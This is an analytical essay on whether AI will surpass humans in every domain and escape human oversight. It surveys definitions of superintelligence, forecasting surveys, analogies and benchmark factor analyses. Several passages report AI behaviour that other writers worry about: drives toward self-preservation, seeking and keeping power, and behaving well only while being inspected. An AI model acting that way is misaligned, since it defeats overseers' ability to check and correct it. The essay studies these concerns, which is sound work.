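# Whether AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence in Every Domain and Outpace Human Oversight

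## What the claim says

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human intellectual abilities. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach human-level AI within the next decade, and see superintelligence as a possible next stage. Some people who expect superintelligence also expect that humans will be unable to oversee it. In the boldest version of this view, AI will surpass people on everything anyone can measure and in further ways no one can imagine, and its human supervisors will understand almost nothing about it.

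That version combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in all domains. He also expects humans to remain in charge, as he explains in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation. Writers use the central terms differently, so those terms must be defined before we can identify exactly where he disagrees with the argument.

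### AGI and superintelligence

A domain is a family of tasks that share skills and standards of success, such as chess, mathematics, persuasion or nursing. Machines have long beaten people in single domains. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither program can do the other's task. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI with as much general intelligence as a person.

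Writers define AGI by comparing AI with different people on different tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are, but current models still lack the necessary breadth. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a much higher bar. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) defines AGI as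 AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. One system could meet the DeepMind definition but not the other two, so a reader learns little from a claim that AGI has or has not arrived unless the definition is given.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses an especially strict definition of general intelligence. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans can't do this, so by his definition they are not general intelligences, and any machine that can is already superintelligent.

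The oldest definition of superintelligence still in regular use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who preferred the word "ultraintelligent". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that would go far beyond "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote "all" so that the definition would include machine design. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument uses no domain other than machine design.

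On the website Edge in 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a general intelligence that outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularized the word, the machine greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The later wording leaves room for exceptions, so a machine that still lost to people at a handful of things would qualify. Yampolskiy allows no exceptions in the 2021 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Superintelligence and Consciousness*, where he describes an entity smarter than all humans in every domain, "a kind of superset of all possible skills". His examples include driving a car, playing chess and doing science.

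AI cannot literally be better than humans in every domain. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe always secures at least a draw, so no machine can reliably beat a competent human at it. To be worth discussing, the claim has to allow for domains where humans can already perform optimally. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, does this by ranking performance within each domain as subhuman, par-human, one of two grades of superhuman, or optimal, where nothing could do better. He defines a superintelligence as one that, in every cognitive domain, is either far better than all humans or optimal.

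All these writers compare the machine with human beings, but they differ on which ones. Good's "any man" is one person at a time. Genewein and colleagues compare their artificial superintelligence (ASI) with organisations. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They also restrict the experts to the technology and culture of 2010, because people get more capable as their tools improve. A large enough group with modern tools might meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.

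The DeepMind group considers one other definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. This could be far harder to meet, because people working with a very strong AI might keep adding something long after the AI had overtaken people working without one. The group sets this definition aside, partly because the name could mislead. Even if humans could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

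### Three strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that AI will exceed humans on most cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast of this kind at Davos in 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Because he said "almost" both times, his forecast could still be correct if nurses, diplomats or the ten best mathematicians alive remain better than AI at their work.

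The every-domain claim is that machines will outperform people, or at least perform perfectly, on every task where both can be scored against a common standard. One lasting exception would refute it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, holds something close to this view. He told an audience in New York that he doubts there is "anything about us that the AIs won't get in the end", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*.

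The strong form concerns capacities that humans cannot conceive of. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three kinds of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective one combines many smaller intellects, and a quality one can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The quality kind is the relevant one, and it need not be better or faster at the things humans can do. A machine could therefore have abilities beyond human reach and still be a poor nurse, so establishing the strong form would not establish the every-domain claim.

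It is hard to say what would count as evidence for the strong form. Yampolskiy sorts tasks into those that are easy for people, those that are hard, and those that no human could learn. His examples of the last group are things that specialised AI could already do in 2020, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing, or reading a person's age, gender and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye. He also borrows a thought experiment from LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the million or so nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain and inserts a device that scrambles their order, always in the same way. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well again, even if the operation took place in infancy. The scrambling would not affect a computer's ability to learn unless its designers had built in an assumption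 about which inputs are neighbours.

Yampolskiy also proposes a test for whether a task is beyond human learning. It involves estimating how fast an average person takes in what the task requires and checking whether 120 years, a generous lifespan, would be enough. If 120 years is too short and a computer needs seconds, people cannot learn the task in any practical sense.

These examples show that machines can do things people cannot do, but not that machines can do things people cannot conceive of. In every case somebody described the task and had a way to check the answer. A researcher with patient records, for instance, can tell whether the program correctly guessed that a patient smokes. No one could give a direct example of an ability people cannot conceive of, because describing it would require conceiving of it. LeCun makes this point in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, saying that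 people think of themselves as general because they cannot imagine the tasks outside their comprehension.

Indirect evidence is still possible. It would count in favour of the strong form if a machine kept producing results that people could verify, such as drugs that worked or predictions that came true, while specialists with unlimited time and the machine's best explanations still could not say why. Observers would struggle, though, to tell whether humans could never understand the results or just had not understood them yet. If specialists always understood the results eventually, that would count against the strong form.

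### The argument in five steps

The case against human oversight runs as follows.

1. Human ability is not near the highest possible.
2. AI ability will keep rising past it.
3. The rise will reach every domain.
4. Oversight needs overseers who can understand, or keep up with, what they oversee.
5. So human oversight will fail.

Oversight here means observing what a system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a definition of failure from earlier work that fits step 5 well: "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". The paper also argues for a wider notion than the one in step 5, in which humanity could lose control of things it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of them.

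Steps 1 and 2 are separate because ability far above the human level could be possible even if nobody ever finds a way to achieve it. Step 3 may ask for more than the conclusion needs. Yampolskiy, who believes step 3, also remarks that an AI would be dangerous if it were superior to humans in only a few strategic domains, so finding one domain where people stay ahead would not necessarily show that they could still oversee AI. Step 4 joins two conditions, and one can hold without the other. A reviewer might be able to understand every line of a computer program and still fail to oversee it because the lines arrive faster than anyone can read them.

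Good did not draw that conclusion himself. He thought humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not explain how to make it docile.

### Who accepts it

Yampolskiy accepts the whole argument. He says he began his research believing that control was achievable, but gave up that belief as he studied the components of possible solutions, each of which looked impossible or nearly so. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he describes a range of possible arrangements between people and AI. At one end, the AI does exactly what people tell it, and a badly phrased order ends in disaster. At the other end, it decides by itself what is good for people, who by definition are no longer in control. He argues that people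 are either unsafe or not in control everywhere in between. Field reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%.

Hinton agrees about AI's abilities but is less certain about what follows. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. Hinton places more hope in the machines' character than in supervision. He thinks developers can still make beings that care about people, and complains that hardly anyone is trying. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language models are not beings, only "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would write. Someone could fully accept this objection to Hinton's view of what AI is and still accept all five steps, since none of them refers to inner experience.

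Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if large collectives of AI systems count. But they say a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they leave open how much diminishing returns will slow its arrival. Yudkowsky also accepts that a superintelligence would have limits, but he takes little comfort from this, comparing it to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant suit to help.

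LeCun rejects the last part of the claim, that AI will outpace human oversight. He thinks that current methods need several conceptual breakthroughs to reach human level, and that no intelligence, human or artificial, can be completely general. But even if AI systems become better than people at scientific research, he says, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor directs doctoral students who may be cleverer than the professor.

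The most recent survey of how common these positions are, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from 20 April to 11 May 2026, tested something near the weak form of the claim. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists under the institute's strict definition. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave the same probability and a median date of 2047. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at the level of electricity and an 11% chance that it will be at the level of the rise of humans. The median expert also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. That forecast was nearly met on 8 May, while the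 survey was still open, when the testing organisation METR added a model to its benchmark that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

An older survey, run in 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues, came closer to the every-domain claim by asking AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date moved to 2116. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests that many respondents had no firm view and were reacting to the wording. The same review warns that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, and that no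 one has a track record at predicting AGI.

On step 2, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

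No survey has tested researchers' views on the whole argument, but two covered parts of its conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a nearly identical question, which shows how much the estimates depend on who is surveyed.

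In a 2025 survey of 111 experts, Field asked whether people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.93, industry engineers and researchers 2.71, and AI safety researchers 1.29. The last average is based on very few people, since safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Respondents who trusted the off switch also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this set of views "AI as controllable tool". The opposing set, "AI as uncontrollable agent", includes the belief that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Respondents who knew the safety literature better were more likely to hold the second set of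 views. Many knew little of it, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, the research field that tries to let people judge work they could not produce or fully assess unaided.

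## The cricket and the space shuttle

People who doubt that humans could control a superintelligence often compare humans with animals. One such comparison, whose author is unknown, uses a cricket and the space shuttle. A cricket cannot build a shuttle, understand how one works, or even conceive of one, since it has no notion of orbits, fuel or engineering. By this analogy, a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to the cricket, so nobody could foresee what it would do or supervise it.

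In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, the journalist Jonathan Cook (2026) gives a short version of the same argument. He writes of superintelligent AI that "by definition, no one will have any idea what it can do", and expects it to care about humans as much as humans care about ants or spiders. But the usual definitions of superintelligence only require it to outperform people. Chess programs outperform every human player, and we still know that their goal is to win at chess.

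### Mice, beetles and gorillas

Other writers have used different animals to support different points. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge focused on speed. He wrote that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by first trying things out in their heads. He expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to bring about an equally large change.

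In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom suggests that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligent AI and humans might be closer to the gap between an average person and a beetle or a worm than to the gap between a genius and an average person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the comparison closest to the cricket one in a podcast with the writer Sam Harris. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he said that humans can build space shuttles and go to the Moon, that mice can't, and that "we think it has something to do with our brains". He was explaining what the word "intelligence" refers to, not yet arguing anything about AI. He said that a wise person asked to define fire centuries ago would have described the hot, bright, orange stuff that comes out of wood and left the theory for later.

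In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what humans decide. The comparison is about power and doesn't depend on what gorillas can conceive of, since a gorilla could lose its forest even if it roughly understood what a man with a chainsaw was doing.

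All these comparisons rank minds from less to more intelligent. But the writer Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, and the paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* both deny that intelligence is a single quantity.

### The comparison as an argument

Written out in full, the cricket argument has three premises:

1. A cricket cannot build, understand or conceive of a space shuttle.
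2. A superintelligence would exceed humans in the same way, and by as much, as humans exceed crickets.
3. Nobody can foresee or supervise what they cannot conceive of.

If all three are true, a superintelligence could do things that humans could neither foresee nor supervise. Sceptics doubt the premise about superintelligence. Nobody disputes the premise about crickets, but it only illustrates a gap in intelligence and gives no evidence that such a gap will exist between AI and humans.

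Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, criticizes the idea of runaway AI but grants that minds far beyond the human level may be possible. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, he points out that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. Evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle, and there may also be minds that people could build but evolution could never reach. He adds that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out. If it is only twice as smart, comparing people to crickets overstates the gap.

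Building a space shuttle, understanding one and conceiving of one are also very different achievements. Almost nobody can build a shuttle and few people understand one in detail, but a six-year-old can conceive of one after seeing a picture. Suppose the gap between a superintelligence and humans were like the gap between an aerospace engineer and that six-year-old. Humans would find it very hard to supervise the superintelligence, but the child, unlike the cricket, can ask the engineer what the shuttle is for and get an answer.

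Foresight can also be partial. Harris suggested to Yudkowsky that chimpanzees cannot "even dimly conceive" of what humans do, and that humans may be in the same position towards a greater intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that people should be very careful about calling something "unknowable", because things that seem incomprehensible after 30 seconds of thought sometimes become clear after five more minutes. He thought only one narrow kind of unpredictability was plausibly essential. The best human Go players could not predict exactly where AlphaGo would play, since anyone who could would have been as good as AlphaGo. But people who had merely watched it play could predict that it would win.

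A supervisor often needs only to predict the result, just as airline passengers can expect to arrive safely without knowing how to fly. AlphaGo's spectators could predict the result because they knew the program's goal. Yudkowsky fears that the builders of a superintelligence will fail to give it the goal they intended. If that happens, confidence that it will achieve its goal is a reason to worry.

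### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that a person with enough time and memory can in principle understand anything that can be explained. In his view, crickets lack this ability, and there is no level above it for a superintelligence to reach.

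Deutsch draws a parallel with computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He proved that a single machine of this kind, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. Extra speed and storage let a universal computer finish sooner and handle larger problems, but they don't change which functions it could compute with unlimited time and tape. Given enough storage and time, a home computer from the 1980s could therefore run any program that runs on a modern supercomputer. Deutsch thinks human thought is universal in a similar sense. An AI could think faster than a person and hold more in mind, but people can extend their speed and memory with paper and machines.

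Turing's result, however, is about following rules, and people can follow rules without understanding what they are doing. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out a superintelligence's program by hand and produce all its answers without understanding any of them. So Deutsch needs a further reason to think that at least some beings that can compute anything computable can also understand anything explicable. His reason is that believing humans cannot explain part of the world amounts to believing in the supernatural. That doesn't seem to follow, because a fact could have a natural explanation that no human brain could take in.

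It is also unclear who has crossed the threshold. If every human has, including people who try hard to learn algebra and never get it, then universality implies little about what a given person will understand. If only some humans have, it would be useful to know which ability makes the difference, and whether there might be another threshold beyond this one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Deutsch could agree, because he would put dogs below the threshold, so the example can't show whether there is a higher threshold that humans haven't crossed.

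The more practical reply is that limits of time and memory can be as binding as limits of kind. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one operation per second, without sleep, the clerk would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first one. Longer lives and better notebooks wouldn't change this much. Running the program on a computer would, but then the computer would be doing the work instead of the clerk.

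Understanding can run into the same limits. In 2016 three computer scientists settled a question about colouring whole numbers with a computer-generated proof that filled about 200 terabytes. Every step is elementary logic, but one person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 250,000 years to read it. Mathematicians can still have good reason to trust the result, because a much smaller program checked the proof. They also understand the question, the answer and the method of checking, which is much more than a cricket understands about a space shuttle.

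Bostrom's view is closer to Deutsch's than his beetle comparison suggests. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his distinction between "direct reach", the tasks that a kind of superintelligence is especially good at, and "indirect reach", which also includes whatever it could do by first creating another kind. A fast mind, a large collective of minds and a qualitatively better mind have different direct reach, but the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually lead to the others. If humans can build even one of them, they have that indirect reach too. But they would have it by delegating the work, and the dispute is about whether they can supervise what they delegate.

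If Deutsch is right that humans can, in principle, grasp any idea that can be explained, the strong form of the claim about superintelligence is false. Oversight could still fail because overseers have limited time to make decisions. A supervisor doesn't need to follow every operation and may only need an explanation short enough to check in that time, but such an explanation may not exist even if Deutsch is right.

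### Brains and culture

People with brains much like ours lived 50,000 years ago and built nothing like a space shuttle. The shuttle's engineers had inherited writing, calculus, metallurgy and much else, and they worked in organisations that no one person could have replaced. The shuttle therefore illustrates the difference between a cricket and a technological civilisation. The difference between a cricket and one human brain is smaller, since a person working alone could not come close to building a shuttle either.

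The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who has written at length about the dangers of advanced AI, takes this problem seriously. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he notes that a single human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has collected cases of explorers who struggled or died in places where local people lived well. One is the Australian expedition of Burke and Wills. Its leaders were intelligent enough, but they did not know how the local Yandruwandha people safely prepared nardoo, a fern, and in 1861 they starved at Cooper Creek while eating it.

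Bostrom (2009) answers this objection in the short essay *Superintelligence*, where he credits human brains with making complex social organisation and the accumulation of technology possible. Every invention and theory, he writes, had to pass through a human intellect. Crickets have existed far longer than humans and have accumulated no technology, so he must be right that brains matter. But this makes intelligence a necessary condition for the shuttle, and a necessary condition can be in place for tens of thousands of years before it leads to anything.

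Bostrom also uses the history of civilisation to argue for superintelligence. In a line from his book listed in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". They filled that niche because they got there first, not because they were best suited to it. On an evolutionary timescale, civilisation began almost as soon as brains became capable of it. Human brains are therefore unlikely to be close to the best possible, though this timing gives little indication of how far they fall short.

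Carlsmith points out that non-human agents, like humans, could form groups and use or create technology. Today's language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they begin with much of the culture that people took millennia to build up. This weakens the objection from culture, because culture could add to machines whatever it adds to brains. It also weakens the cricket comparison, because a machine that learned from human books shares many concepts with its overseers.

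A large population of AI systems could still accumulate discoveries faster than people could learn them. Humans would then be a little like an adult from 50,000 years ago at mission control. He would have no idea what was going on, but a baby from his tribe, raised in Houston, might have grown up to fly the shuttle. Education could not help a cricket, but it could close this kind of gap in about 25 years if the subject did not advance too far in the meantime.

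### Crickets did not design humans

Crickets had no control over how humans evolved, but developers choose an AI system's training data and objectives, test it before release, and can discard versions they don't like. An article on the gorilla problem in the Taipei Times (2024) acknowledges that the ancestors of gorillas produced the human lineage by pure chance, whereas humans would have deliberately made a machine that outsmarted them.

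Carlsmith calls arguments from chimpanzees and gorillas "suggestive, but far from airtight". He considers their most important weakness to be that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, while people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI. He also mentions smaller weaknesses. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on them. Human control over other species is also limited, as farmers' trouble with locusts shows.

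Being able to shape a process does not guarantee the intended result. Carlsmith acknowledges this and finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Natural selection led humans to reproduce partly by making sex pleasurable, but humans then invented contraception. Training similarly adjusts a machine learning system until it behaves well on the training examples, but this does not establish how it will behave elsewhere. The parallel is imperfect because, unlike natural selection, developers can plan ahead, examine a system and correct it before anyone relies on it.

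The designer's advantage might also be temporary. In the intelligence explosion that Good described, people design only the first machine. After several generations, humans would have almost no influence on the newest system unless every machine in the chain had faithfully passed on what its makers wanted.

### How people oversaw the shuttle

No single person understood all of the space shuttle, which makes it an awkward example for anyone who thinks that overseers must understand what they oversee. NASA said it had more than 2.5 million parts. Rockwell built the orbiter, Rocketdyne its main engines, Martin Marietta the external fuel tank and Morton Thiokol the solid-fuel boosters. Before each flight, the groups responsible for these parts reported whether theirs was ready. A manager who couldn't design a turbopump could still halt the launch because of one of these reports. NASA flew 135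 missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two of them, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, and wrote an appendix on the shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers had been right, he observed, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

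The full record of 135 flights lets us compare the two estimates. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses was 1.35, and the chance of losing at least two shuttles was about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing at least two was about one in a million.

Engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000.

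Feynman traced part of the managers' confidence to the way they treated warnings. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of them. One ring had eroded a third of the way through, which NASA officials took to mean a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were never supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He thought much better of the flight software, which an independent group tested as an adversary to the programmers.

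The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised against flying in the forecast cold because the booster's O-rings sealed less well at low temperatures. NASA managers at Marshall challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, and Columbia broke up on its return.

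In both cases, people inside the programme knew enough to worry, but their worry did not change the decision. The shuttle's history therefore supports modest optimism. Overseers can govern a machine that none of them fully understands if somebody understands each important part and the people in charge listen.

AI less clearly meets the first of those conditions. Engineers designed each part of the shuttle for a known purpose, whereas training produces the inner workings of a neural network, and developers have to discover afterwards what they do. A thousand crickets could not oversee the shuttle any better than one, because dividing the work among more overseers helps only if each piece is simple enough for one of them to understand.

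A shuttle also doesn't try to resist inspection. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He worries about AI systems that would work to gain and keep power. An inspector of such a system would have to consider that it might behave well only while someone is checking.

NASA could also learn from its failures. After Challenger, it grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years and redesigned the booster joints, then completed 87 missions before it lost Columbia. Carlsmith is concerned with failures that would permanently disempower humans, who could not then redesign the system and try again.

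## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Calling a machine "smarter than us" assumes that one scale can measure both machines and people. Kevin Kelly thinks there is no such scale. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he says that no scientific evidence supports ranking animals as different as octopuses, parrots, gorillas and squirrels by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly compares ranking minds to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, even though every living species has been evolving for equally long. He concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

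Among people, though, psychologists have found something that looks a lot like a single scale.

### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that one general ability, which he called g, contributes to all of them.

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and memory for digits, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.4. (At a correlation of 0, a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and at 1 it predicts it exactly.) Rescaling the scores so that each test has a variance, a measure of spread, of 1 makes the total variance 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible. Because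 the correlations are all equal, every test gets the same weight, and the component's share of the variance is (1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4, or 55%. The share would be 25% if the tests were unrelated and 100% if they all measured exactly the same thing. For real tests it is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

The g factor is a useful measurement. Sets of tests designed by different researchers give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g helps predict how people will do at school and at work. But Krakauer separates this statistical regularity from the claim that one thing in the mind causes it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's could arise without any general ability. If the mind had a great many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would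 share about half of the abilities that each one uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. The first component of four such tests would account for about 62% of the variance, although nothing in the mind would correspond to it.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. He points out that if scientists tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, all the results would correlate. The scientists could extract a "physical g factor", but fitness would still depend on many different things.

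A correlation also describes only the population that took the tests. Arithmetic scores help predict vocabulary scores among people, but not among pocket calculators and dictionaries. Even for humans, g leaves out abilities in which people hardly differ. Nearly every adult can pick out a mug on a cluttered desk, so scores on a test of this would barely vary and would contribute almost nothing to g, yet engineers spent decades getting machines to do it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that vision and solving verbal puzzles belong to a single ability. They add that language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, which clearly doesn't establish that the models have human-level general intelligence. At best, success on such tests correlates with other abilities only among humans.

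IQ has another limitation as a scale for machines. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. On the usual American scale, an IQ of 145 means scoring higher than all but about one person in 740. An IQ of 1,000 is meaningless because no one in any population could have that rank.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

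Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported a strong one. Three 2026 analyses of newer models also found a strong factor: one by Krakauer, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh), and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu).

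| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Zhu counts the same model at two effort settings as two models. The average correlation between his benchmarks is 0.79, about twice the figure in the example with four human tests. The correlation between benchmarks depends little on their subjects. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model.

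AI scores therefore look more like a single quantity than human scores do, partly because the models differ in age and newer ones tend to be better at everything. A comparison of cars from 1950 to 2020 would also find a strong general factor, since newer cars are faster, safer and more reliable, even though different engineers worked on the engines, brakes and airbags. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar correction, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but his estimate of the fall is very uncertain, and its range includes no fall. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, corrected for model size instead, which lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. So a weaker general factor seems to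 remain after either correction.

Researchers agree much less about what is left over. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Another team found eight factors in 60 models. The count depends partly on the choice of tests and the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need different tests from humans, much as children need different tests from adults.

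After subtracting the general component, Krakauer found that competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science questions, as was school arithmetic with short programming tasks. Most of the other correlations turned negative, and the average across all pairs was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general component had hidden. The two positive correlations may well be real, but the negative average would appear whether or not such abilities exist. When five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, as these did, subtracting it makes the remaining scores add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be near −0.25.

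Larger samples and tests of prediction give better evidence that more than one factor underlies benchmark scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. One general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the scores well, and gains from larger model size on one benchmark could accompany worse performance on another. Zhu tested whether a model's results on other benchmarks could predict its score on a benchmark that resembles paid work. A single average predicted most of the variance in those scores (about 77%), and three factors predicted slightly more (about 81%).

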